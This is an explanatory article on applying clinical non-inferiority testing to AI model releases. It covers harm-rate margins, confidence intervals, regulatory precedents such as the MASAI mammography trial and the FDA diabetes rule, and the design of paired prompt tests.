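# Non-inferiority testing of new AI models against a reference model

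## How a non-inferiority test works

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test of whether something new is worse than an existing comparator by more than a set margin. The margin is the small loss that the testers will tolerate, and they agree on it before they see any data. Medical researchers have used such tests for decades, usually because giving some patients a placebo would be unethical when an effective treatment already exists. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to the method, gives the example of a drug to prevent tuberculosis, whose developers might accept a slightly smaller benefit in exchange for simpler dosing or fewer side effects.

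AI developers face a similar choice when they replace one model with another. Suppose a company has trained a new model (the candidate model) that writes better code and answers harder questions than the one it now offers (the reference model). The company has to decide whether the candidate is at least about as safe. One kind of evidence is each model's harm rate, the share of test prompts or interactions in which graders judge the model's response harmful. The two rates will almost never be identical, so the company sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in the harm rate it will accept. It then assesses whether the candidate's rate could be higher than the reference model's by more than that margin.

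### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between the two harm rates, that result alone doesn't justify releasing the candidate, because the test may have used too few prompts. The test starts from the hypothesis that the two rates are equal (the null hypothesis). It rejects that hypothesis only if data at least as lopsided as those observed would be rare if the rates were equal, by convention less than 5% of the time. With few prompts, almost no result is lopsided enough to meet that threshold.

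Suppose a reference model has a true harm rate of 2% and a candidate has a rate of 4%. If each model is tested on its own set of 200 prompts, a typical result is 4 harmful responses from the reference and 8 from the candidate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true differences consistent with the data, is then about −1.3 to +5.3 percentage points. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. A test of this size would detect the doubled harm rate only about one time in five. If the same models are tested on 5,000 prompts each and show the same rates, the interval is 1.3 to 2.7 points, which excludes zero, so the difference is significant.

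Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results* (August 2026), rank this misreading among the most widespread in the scientific literature. According to a University of Oxford summary of their work, it appears in about half of research papers and conference presentations. It is a logical error because, as Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a conventional p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never in its favour.

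In a release decision, the mistake also creates an incentive to run smaller, noisier evaluations, because they make the candidate more likely to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate truly scores 0.20 below the reference on a quality measure, the tolerated drop is 0.05, and the standard error of the measurement (its typical chance error) is 0.10. A rule that releases the candidate unless the data demonstrate an excessive drop passes it with probability 0.558. A non-inferiority rule, which releases the candidate only if the data exclude an excessive drop, passes it with probability 0.00083.

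They also simulated a test with 32 categories of 512 examples each, in which the candidate fell too far in exactly one category. The candidate passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. The drop was 0.022 and the limit was 0.020, so few of the releases under the "no detected harm" rule would have done much damage. But in the example with the 0.20 drop, the candidate fell by four times its limit and still passed more often than not. Adding categories also raised the pass rate under the "no detected harm" rule, which was 92.7% with a single category, because the usual correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each one.

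A third rule ignores uncertainty and passes the candidate if its observed score falls within the tolerance. In the same 32-category simulation, this rule released the harmful candidate about 41% of the time. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports similar rates. With 20 to 200 simulated test items and a tolerance of three percentage points, the observed-score rule promoted between 29% and 42% of candidates that were truly worse. The paper's own statistical gate still promoted 22–35% of them, so a more sophisticated analysis did not make up for the small number of test items.

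### The reversed hypotheses

A non-inferiority test moves the burden of proof. Write $p_{\text{new}}$ for the candidate's true harm rate, $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, and $M$ for the margin. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\; p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{ref}} \ge M \qquad\qquad H_1:\; p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{ref}} < M$$

The null hypothesis in a non-inferiority test is that the candidate is unacceptably worse than the reference model. If there is too little data to reject it, the candidate fails. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the same null and alternative hypotheses for drugs. Its null is $C - T \ge M$, where $C$ is the effect of the established drug, $T$ is the effect of the new one, and $M$ is the non-inferiority margin. The order of subtraction is reversed for harm rates because a lower harm rate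 is better, whereas a higher drug effect is better.

To run the test, take the observed difference in harm rates $\hat d$ and its standard error $SE$, and compute

$$z = \frac{\hat d - M}{SE}$$

The candidate passes if $z$ is below −1.96. If its true excess harm is exactly $M$, it will pass by chance in 2.5% of tests, and less often if the excess is larger. The probability of passing an unacceptable candidate in any one test is therefore at most 2.5%, provided the sample is large enough for the normal approximation to hold. Statisticians call this a one-sided error rate because it counts only mistaken passes.

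Rearranging the condition gives $\hat d + 1.96 \times SE < M$. The left-hand side is the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval, so the test can be done without computing $z$, by checking that the interval's upper end lies below the margin. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, but an error at the lower end, where the candidate looks safer, cannot let an unsafe model through. The European Medicines Agency recommends the same procedure, with the margin written into the trial protocol beforehand, in an older guideline that it plans to replace. The draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until 31 May 2026.

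With a margin of one percentage point and 200 prompts per model, the candidate from the earlier example correctly fails, since the upper end of its interval is 5.3 points. But a candidate would also fail if it and the reference each gave exactly four harmful responses, because the upper end would be about 2.7 points. At harm rates near 2%, a candidate with the same observed rate as the reference passes only with about 1,500 or more prompts per model. A candidate that is truly as safe as the reference needs about 3,100 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing. These figures assume separate prompts for each model.

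### Where the interval can fall

Schumi and Wittes distinguish five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority trial. Here they are in terms of harm rates, with a margin of one percentage point and with their last outcome split in two:

| 95% interval for candidate minus reference (percentage points) | Reading |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to −0.2 | Superior, and therefore also non-inferior |
| −0.5 to 0.6 | Non-inferior, superiority unproven |
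| −0.8 to 1.9 | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Non-inferior and also significantly worse |
| 0.4 to 1.8 | Significantly worse, non-inferiority unproven |
| 1.3 to 2.7 | Worse by more than the margin |

A release rule has to treat an inconclusive result as a failure, otherwise it goes back to requiring only "no detected harm". This means good candidates also fail when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues ran their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 0.03. Every proposed update failed and the old model stayed in place, even in a second experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. A developer can at least keep using the old model, since it still runs.

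In the fourth row, the candidate is demonstrably less safe than the reference, because the interval lies entirely above zero, but it is also non-inferior, because the interval lies entirely below the margin. The FDA lists the same case for drugs. Both statements hold because "non-inferior" means "not worse by as much as the margin", and a big enough test will detect losses smaller than that. At harm rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, an interval as narrow as the one in the table requires nearly 19,000 prompts per model. A company with that much data could truthfully announce that its new model is non-inferior in safety while knowing that it is worse. Outsiders therefore learn little from the word alone, and anyone reporting such a test should publish the interval and the margin with it.

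A superiority test uses the same interval to check whether the candidate is better by any amount. For harm rates, that means the upper end must be below zero. Testers can check for non-inferiority first and superiority second without correcting for multiple tests, because a candidate that passes the superiority test also passes the non-inferiority test. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, object that the labels favour the new drug. A new drug that is slightly worse than the old one counts as non-inferior, while one that is better by less than the margin counts as superior, even though the old drug is non-inferior to it by the same standard. The same objection applies to the first row of the table, where the candidate may be safer by as little as 0.2 points. The company has already declared a difference of that size too small to matter when the candidate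 is worse.

An equivalence test, unlike a non-inferiority test, has a margin on both sides and passes only if the whole confidence interval (by convention a 90% one) fits between them. Regulators want this for generic drugs, which should be neither weaker nor stronger than the original. It would be a strange requirement for a model release, since it would reject a candidate for being much safer than its predecessor. People confuse the two tests partly because researchers once called non-inferiority trials "clinical equivalence trials". The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely support the claim that two drugs are equivalent or similar. By the same reasoning, a non-inferiority result is not enough to support the claim that a new model is "as safe as our last model".

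### A worked example: AI-supported mammography

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which takes a lot of their time and still misses some cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI, a randomised trial of an arrangement that needs fewer readings by radiologists. An AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The control group had the standard double reading without AI.

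A single reader might miss more cancers, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A lower rate is better, as with a harm rate.

The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the criterion: the trial would succeed if the rate with AI was not more than 20% larger than without it. The entry first appeared three days before enrolment began, and its last update dates from March 2024, before the two-year follow-up could have ended. It justifies the 20% by weighing interval cancers against workload. The investigators were prepared to risk some extra missed cancers because the programme stood to save so much reading time. (It did. The position paper *European Cancer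 Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the cut in radiologists' reading workload at 44%.)

The margin is a percentage of the control rate, so the test uses the ratio of the two interval cancer rates. The null hypothesis is that this ratio is 1.20 or more, and the test rejects it if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 1.20.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The interval also contains 1, and the p-value for a difference was 0.41, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

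The p-value of 0.41 is for the hypothesis that the two rates are equal, so it does not mean that the trial found nothing. The European position paper describes the 12% fall as "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design", which is accurate but easy to misread that way. Testing the same data against a ratio of 1.20 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, below the 0.025 limit. The data do not show whether AI-supported reading is better than double reading or the same, but they do exclude, at the conventional standard, that it is worse by 20% or more, which is what the investigators set out to learn.

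The trial passed only narrowly, though. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. On the standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20. If the two methods had been equally good, with 93 cancers expected in each group, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of clearing its margin. It passed because the observed rate was lower with AI. Sensitivity, a secondary result that measures the share of cancers that screening caught, was also better with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers are so rare that the test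 was short of data even with more than 100,000 participants, and developers who want to compare models on rare and serious harms should expect the same difficulty.

### From a clinical trial to a model release

Most parts of the trial have a counterpart in a release decision. The candidate model corresponds to AI-supported reading, the reference model to double reading, the test prompts to the women in the trial, and the harm rate to the interval cancer rate. The candidate's gain in usefulness corresponds to the saving in radiologists' time, and it is the reason for tolerating any increase in harm. The margin works the same way in both settings and can be a ratio or a difference. With a reference harm rate of 2%, a relative margin of 20% would allow the candidate a rate of up to 2.4%. The test does not determine whether that increase is acceptable.

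Comparing models differs from running a clinical trial in other ways. Each woman in MASAI went through one kind of screening, so the investigators needed randomisation to make the two groups comparable. Two models can answer the same prompts, which removes differences in difficulty between prompt sets and makes the estimate more precise if the models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. A model can also answer the same prompt differently when asked again. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model compared with a fresh run of itself may show a nonzero difference, which is odd from a clinical point of view and means that part of any observed gap may come from sampling alone.

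Models also have no natural placebo. In drug research, comparing a new drug with an established one is usually an indirect way to show the FDA that the new drug works better than a placebo. The trial has no placebo group, so earlier trials of the established drug have to supply that comparison. This gives the margin an upper limit, because a new drug that loses the established drug's entire effect is no better than a placebo. It's hard to say what the equivalent of a placebo would be for a harm rate. A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, which makes it the safest possible comparator but a useless one. A version of the reference model without its safety training comes closer, but a developer would have to build and test one on purpose. The FDA's guidance also explicitly does not cover the use of non-inferiority designs to evaluate a drug's safety, so a developer who tests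 harm rates this way can use its statistical methods but not its reasons for choosing a margin.

The sample also differs. MASAI enrolled women who were eligible for the screening programme, the people its result would affect. Testers write or collect safety prompts, and may choose them because they are likely to provoke harmful responses. If they do, the confidence interval reflects sampling variation among prompts of that kind and doesn't show how the two models compare in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues similarly limit their guarantee to the scores and test distributions that the developer specified, excluding later shifts in use.

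A standard treatment can stay the standard for many years, while a reference model may last only until the next release. If each accepted candidate becomes the reference for the next one, losses that were each within the margin can add up to a large loss. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep.

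## Choosing the margin

The more loss each test permits, the faster biocreep could erode safety. No statistical formula can determine how much loss to permit. Drug regulators have the most developed method for choosing this margin. They estimate how much better the established drug works than a placebo, then decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose.

### M1 and M2

The FDA uses M1 for the established drug's whole effect over placebo and M2 for the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. M2 cannot exceed M1 and is usually smaller. The trial uses M2 as its margin.

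To estimate M1, statisticians pool the results of earlier placebo-controlled trials and use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the effect, not the average. If they set M1 at 10 points and the established drug's true effect was only 7, a new drug could lose the entire effect and still pass. The FDA therefore wants all relevant trials included in the pooled estimate, since leaving out one that found no benefit would inflate M1. If there is only one earlier trial, the FDA suggests using the lower end of a 99% interval as a cautious option. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) similarly calls for the established treatment to have a substantial and precisely estimated benefit, ideally from several good trials.

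The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows how to calculate a margin. In pooled placebo-controlled trials, the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points, so M1 was 2.1. The FDA decided that a new clot-dissolving drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The new trial had to rule out the possibility that reteplase raised the death rate by 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug. Half of the average effect would have been 1.3 points, so using the lower end of the interval, as a caution about the old data, narrowed the margin by about a fifth.

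The FDA enforces M1, which is estimated from data, more strictly than M2, which is a judgement. It would rarely accept a trial that failed to exclude a loss of M1, because the new drug might then have no effect. But it might accept a trial that excluded a loss of 52% of the effect when M2 was set at 50%. It wants a smaller M2 when treatment failure is irreversible, as with death, and allows a larger one when the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other advantage.

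Keeping half the effect has become the usual practice in cardiovascular trials, partly to limit their size. The FDA acknowledges that a stricter M2 might be clinically reasonable but would usually make the trials too large to run. Half is therefore a compromise between patients' needs and feasibility, and it has no special standing outside cardiovascular trials.

Drug companies disliked M2. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called it subjective and argued that it penalised drugs for the design of their trial. A drug tested against a placebo only has to show some effect, while a drug tested against an established treatment has to keep a set fraction of that treatment's effect. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA's final version offered no new definition.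 The FDA defended M2 by citing a 1995 policy statement that a new treatment must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, causes irreversible harm or is seriously contagious. EFSPI's argument has some force when the regulator only needs to know whether a drug works, but little for a model release, because the company wants to know how the candidate compares with the model it would replace.

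### Fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The estimates from the old trials and the new trial both contain chance error. Statisticians have two ways of allowing for this.

In the fixed-margin method, which the FDA used for reteplase, they work in this order:

1. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the established drug's effect over placebo and take its lower end as M1.
2. Choose the fraction of the effect that the new drug must keep, which turns M1 into M2.
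3. Run the new trial and check that its own 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of M2.

In the synthesis method, statisticians fix only the fraction of the reference's effect to keep, not a margin in percentage points or any other unit. After the new trial, they combine the old and new estimates in one calculation with a single confidence interval.

Write $\hat e$ for the established drug's estimated effect over placebo and $SE_H$ for its standard error. Write $\hat g$ for the new drug's estimated effect minus the established drug's, $SE_N$ for the standard error of that difference, and $q$ for the fraction to keep. Higher values are better here. Under the fixed-margin method, the new drug passes if

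$$\hat g + (1-q)\,\hat e - 1.96\,\big[SE_N + (1-q)\,SE_H\big] > 0$$

and under the synthesis method it passes if

$$\hat g + (1-q)\,\hat e - 1.96\,\sqrt{SE_N^2 + (1-q)^2\,SE_H^2} > 0$$

The two methods differ only in how they combine the two standard errors. The fixed-margin method adds them, which gives a larger total than the synthesis method's square root of the summed squares, so it is always stricter. It allows for bad luck in both sets of trials at once, whereas the synthesis method accounts for independent errors partly cancelling out.

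The draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an example where the established drug improves some score by 13 points over placebo, with a confidence interval of 10 to 16 and a standard error of 1.53. If the new drug must keep half the effect, the fixed margin is 5 points, half the lower end of that interval. If the new trial finds that the new drug is 2.5 points worse, with a standard error of 1.5, the confidence interval extends to a loss of 5.4 points and the drug fails. The synthesis method adds half of the 13-point effect to the trial result, so the combined estimate is −2.5 + 6.5 = 4.0, with a standard error of 1.68. The lower end of its confidence interval is 0.7, which is above zero, so the same drug passes.

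The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method, partly because people can debate and justify the margin before anyone analyses the new trial. Both methods rely on the constancy assumption, and the FDA also regards the fixed-margin method's extra strictness as some protection if the established drug now works slightly less well than in the old trials. The EMA is less confident in this protection, because the amount of protection depends on the new trial's standard error, which nobody knows in advance. It might accept the synthesis method as evidence that a drug beats placebo, but it wants a clinical reason for the margin when the claim is that a new drug isn't unacceptably worse than an old one, and only a fixed margin can have such a reason.

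### What the European draft would change

In its 2005 guideline, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires both clinical and statistical grounds for every margin and states that no rule can cover all situations. The EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace that guideline, but the EMA still listed it as a draft in August 2026, with the consultation closed.

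In the draft, the grounds for choosing a margin depend on the purpose of the trial. If a company wants to show that its drug works better than placebo, it can base the margin mainly on statistics from the old trials. If it wants to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one, it has to explain what the permitted loss would mean for patients. Setting the margin as a fraction of the existing drug's effect is not enough, because a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency also wants a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

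The EMA is also stricter than the FDA about justifying a margin on practical grounds. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a clinically important loss, the EMA wants the company to admit this rather than pick a margin that it can meet. A company also may not widen the margin because it expects its drug to have other advantages. Regulators can weigh those advantages after the trial has demonstrated them. The 20% margin in the mammography trial would be hard to defend by this standard, since the investigators justified it with the reading time they expected to save. AI developers would face the same objection if they used expected gains in usefulness to argue for a wider non-inferiority margin on safety.

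### The antibiotic margins

Antibiotic trials show what can happen when a margin isn't based on what the comparator achieves. In 1992 the FDA's anti-infective division advised companies to set the margin according to the cure rate in the trial. The new drug could be up to 10 percentage points worse if the better of the two drugs cured at least 90% of patients, up to 15 points worse if it cured 80–89%, and up to 20 points worse if it cured 70–79%.

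Widening the margin was meant to keep trials of harder-to-cure infections small. Cure rates near 50% vary more by chance than rates near 100%, so these trials need more patients to exclude the same difference. A trial with a 20-point margin needs only a quarter as many patients as one with a 10-point margin.

But a low cure rate can also mean that the established antibiotic does little, so the sliding scale allowed the largest loss where a company had the least reason to assume that the comparator worked well. Suppose 75% of patients recover on the established drug and 65% on a placebo, because the infection often clears up by itself. M1 is then at most 10 points, but the scale allows a loss of 20. A new antibiotic with a 58% cure rate could count as non-inferior even though it is worse than a placebo.

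In 2001 the FDA announced that it no longer used the scale. It told companies to specify and justify a margin in each protocol, and referred them to an international guideline that bases the margin on past evidence of the comparator's effect. Margins of 10 to 15 points remain common in antibiotic trials. The FDA says this is because antibiotics tend to have very large effects over placebo in the conditions where companies now run such trials, so a loss of that size leaves most of the benefit intact. These margins are similar to those on the old scale, but companies now have to show that the comparator's effect is large enough to justify them.

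### A margin for safety: the 2008 diabetes rule

Most drug margins limit a loss of benefit, whereas a release decision needs a limit on added harm. The FDA set such a limit for diabetes drugs in 2008. It had been approving these drugs because they lowered blood sugar, but some seemed to endanger the heart. The FDA (2018) later cited an analysis of 42 trials which suggested that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. It also cited trials of muraglitazar in which 1.47% of patients who took the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% in the control groups.

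Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to compare the rate of serious cardiovascular events in patients who took its drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, so the data had to rule out an 80% increase in risk. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company generally had to run a further trial after the drug went on sale to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial was generally unnecessary.

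The drugs were not meant to protect the heart, so the FDA could not derive either number from a drug's effect over placebo. Most members of its advisory committee had thought an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable, and 1.3 is the middle of that range. The looser limit of 1.8 let drugs reach patients sooner. If a drug adds no risk, a trial needs about 122 cardiovascular events for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, but about 611 to exclude 1.3. The trial of semaglutide before its approval, with 3,297 patients, was designed around 122 events.

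The FDA also warned companies not to look only at the upper end of the interval. A best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end were below 1.8. The interval would then run from about 1.25 to 1.8, so the drug would be demonstrably harmful despite being within the limit. The FDA refused to treat this result, listed in the table of possible outcomes as "non-inferior and also significantly worse", as an unqualified pass. AI developers could likewise require a reassuring best estimate as well as an interval that stays within the margin.

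By 2018 companies had completed eight large trials under the rule. None found an excess cardiovascular risk, and some, including the semaglutide trial, found a reduction. The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020 and stopped recommending that every new diabetes drug "uniformly rule out" a set degree of risk, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on T2D Medication Safety Trials*. The replacement draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), recommends safety data from at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for at least a year and 500 for at least two. It also recommends minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. The FDA can still require a company to exclude a meaningful degree of risk if there is a specific reason for concern.

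This history does not show that the margins were too strict, since the clean results came from trials that companies ran because of the rule. Companies may have dropped riskier drugs before reaching that stage. The advisers objected that the FDA applied one test to every drug, whether or not early data suggested a problem. A developer with dozens of harm categories could instead reserve formal margins for the most serious ones and for any where early tests suggest the candidate is worse than the reference model.

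### What can justify a margin for a model

The diabetes rule is a better precedent for AI than M1 and M2, because its margin was simply a decision about how much extra harm to risk. A developer still has to justify its margin, and could start from the harm users would experience, what the reference model's safeguards achieve, or the precision of the test.

The margin can be set as a number of extra harmful responses per million uses. If a model handles a billion conversations a month, and the company could accept at most 2,000 additional responses a month with dangerous medical advice, the margin is 2 per million conversations. A margin of half a percentage point would permit 5,000 per million, or five million a month. To set the margin this way, the company has to specify the kind of harm and how bad it is, and it can choose a much smaller number for instructions that could help someone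 build a weapon than for rude replies. This measure is also the closest equivalent to the "acceptable increase in risk" that the EMA wants for safety margins.

Measuring a difference of 2 per million directly would take millions of ordinary prompts, so developers test on prompts that provoke harmful responses more often and convert the margin to match. Suppose the company's monitoring shows that the reference model gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of every million conversations, while the rate on the test prompts is 2%. An extra 2 per million is a 10% increase, so the company could allow the candidate up to 2.2% on the test. This conversion assumes that a candidate that is 10% worse on the test prompts is also 10% worse in ordinary use. That could easily be false, so the company should check it against monitoring data from earlier releases. The company should also recalculate the margin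 if usage grows, because an extra 2 per million would harm twice as many people if the number of conversations doubled.

**A share of the safety gain.** The closest equivalent of M1 is the difference in harm rates between the reference model and a version of it without safeguards. Developers can run both on the same prompts in the same week, so they don't have to rely on old data as drug researchers do. If the version without safeguards has a harm rate of 40% and the reference has 2%, the gain is 38 points. Requiring a new model to keep half of that gain, as in cardiovascular trials, would permit a harm rate of 21%, which is too high for any company to defend in public. Even requiring it to keep 95% would permit 3.9%, nearly double the reference rate. The EMA's objection to fractions applies fully here, because a fixed fraction permits more harm the worse the model would be without safeguards.

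This comparison is more useful as an upper limit on the margin. Suppose the rates for another type of harm are 0.5% without safeguards and 0.1% with them. With a margin of half a percentage point, a candidate whose safeguards did nothing would pass. The antibiotic scale had the same flaw, and a developer would discover it only by testing the version without safeguards.

**Measurement noise.** A developer could also run the reference model twice, see how much its harm rate varies, and accept any candidate whose excess falls within that range, since the test cannot reliably detect smaller differences. The margin would then depend on the size of the test rather than on how much harm is acceptable. At a harm rate of 2%, chance alone produces differences of up to about 2.7 percentage points between two sets of 200 prompts, and up to about 0.27 points between two sets of 20,000. A company using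 the smaller test would have a margin ten times as wide, so it would gain by testing less.

A noise-based margin also defeats the purpose of the test. Suppose the company sets the margin at 1.96 standard errors of the difference. The candidate passes if $\hat d + 1.96 \times SE < M$, and with $M = 1.96 \times SE$ this reduces to $\hat d < 0$, so the company is only comparing two observed rates, without the confidence interval. With 200 prompts per model, a candidate with twice the reference's harm rate of 2% would pass about one time in ten, and a candidate as safe as the reference would fail at least half the time.

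Noise should determine the size of the test, not the margin. If the acceptable increase in harmful responses is smaller than the test can detect, the company needs more prompts or more responses to each prompt. If it can't get them, it should say that the test can't settle the question, as the EMA asks drug companies to do. Of the three approaches, only counting the extra harmful responses shows how much harm the margin would allow in practice. A margin would be hard to defend without that count, although the comparison with an unsafeguarded model can still reveal that a margin is far too wide.

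### Differences and ratios

In evaluating clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA used a difference margin of 1.05 percentage points for reteplase but a ratio margin for a later drug, tenecteplase. It switched because heart attack care was improving and death rates were falling even among patients on placebo, so a drug could take fewer points off the death rate than before. The proportion of deaths that a drug prevented seemed more stable.

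The comparator was alteplase, which cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo, a reduction of 0.22. To keep half of that reduction, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 of the placebo risk. That is 1.14 times the risk on alteplase (0.89/0.78), so the trial had to rule out a death rate 14% higher than with alteplase. The upper limit in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

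Researchers sometimes choose a ratio and then convert it into a fixed difference, which permits a larger relative increase if the event rate is lower than expected. Slides from the Forum for Collaborative Research describe ACUITY, a trial that compared two blood thinners. The investigators would accept a 25% increase in deaths, heart attacks and unplanned procedures. They expected these events in 6.5% of patients on the standard drug, so they set the margin at 1.625 percentage points. If the true rate had been 3%, that margin would have permitted a 54% increase.

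The gap between the two kinds of margin is much wider at the low rates that developers hope to see in their models:

| Reference harm rate | Highest rate allowed by a 0.5-point difference | Highest rate allowed by a ratio of 1.3 | Extra harmful responses per million (difference) | Extra harmful responses per million (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 13% | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
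| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.13% | 5,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.013% | 5,000 | 30 |

The two margins are equally strict at a reference rate of about 1.7%. At 0.1%, the difference margin allows the harm rate to rise sixfold, while the ratio margin allows it to rise by less than a third. If a company chose a difference margin of half a percentage point when its models had a harm rate of 10%, and never revised it, the margin would offer almost no protection once its models had improved.

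Ratios are too lenient when the reference rate is high, because the allowed increase grows with that rate. With a reference rate of 10%, a ratio of 1.3 permits 30,000 extra harmful responses per million. The antibiotic scale had a similar effect, letting the share of patients who were not cured roughly double, from 10% to 20% at the top of the scale and from 25% to 45% lower down. A ratio also cannot be calculated if the reference model gives no harmful responses in the test, because that would mean dividing by zero.

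A developer can avoid both problems by setting a margin for the difference and another for the ratio, and requiring the candidate to meet both. The difference margin limits the absolute increase when rates are high, and the ratio margin prevents a large relative increase when they are low. Rare harms then need a larger test, because ruling out a 30% increase in something that almost never happens takes a great many prompts.

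### Who should set it, and when

In drug development, the company proposes a margin and the regulator can reject it. The EMA also publishes acceptable margins for some diseases and expects companies to follow them. An AI developer that sets its own margin has nobody who can reject it, and its staff have obvious reasons to prefer a wide one. The EU's code for general-purpose AI uses the phrase "negligible margin of error", which somebody still has to turn into a number.

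The team that trained the candidate is a poor choice to set the margin, because a narrow one could block its own work. It would be better if the company's safety staff proposed the margin, with advice from specialists in each type of harm, and someone outside the company could reject it. The EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives when clinical evidence is sparse. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, that would mean consulting doctors and the chatbot's users, so the people who profit from the release would not be the only ones deciding how much harm is acceptable.

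Developers should fix the margin before anyone runs the candidate on the test prompts, and preferably before training ends, because they often see intermediate scores during training. The written record should also specify the prompts, the grading method, the harm categories, and whether the margin is a difference, a ratio or both. Otherwise a developer could keep the same margin and get the result it wants by changing one of these. The EMA strongly discourages changing a margin after the fact because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice.

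A good reason to revise a margin later is that the assumptions behind it were wrong. The FDA accepts that researchers may have to reduce M1 after a trial if the patients or the quality of the data differ from what they assumed. A developer might find that the reference model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than the 2% it expected, so that a margin of half a percentage point now permits a sixfold increase. It should then tighten the margin, even if the candidate would have passed under the old one. It should not loosen the margin after seeing the results, because the amount of harm considered acceptable would then depend on the candidate's own score.

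## Testing two models on the same prompts

Once the margin is written down, the developer can run the test. The most efficient design usually gives both models the same prompts and compares their responses one prompt at a time.

### The procedure

The developer fixes the candidate before the test begins, along with the margin, the prompts and the scoring instructions. A developer that tests many versions of a model and releases whichever one passes will sooner or later release a bad one by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the limit allowed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when the error rate allowed for each test was a hundred times stricter. It's simpler to choose one candidate using separate development prompts and test only that one. If it fails and the developer repairs it, the retest needs new prompts.

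Some machine learning researchers already fix their margins in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a preregistered margin of 2 percentage points for its accuracy comparisons and notes that its paired tests could not support a smaller margin.

The scoring instructions matter because many developers use automated judges, language models that label responses as harmful or harmless. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and gave both versions to several judges. The new wording changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same judge did. With GPT-5.6-sol, a more capable judge, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning. But with a weaker judge, a company that picked its wording after seeing the scores could shift the result by far more than a margin of half a percentage point.

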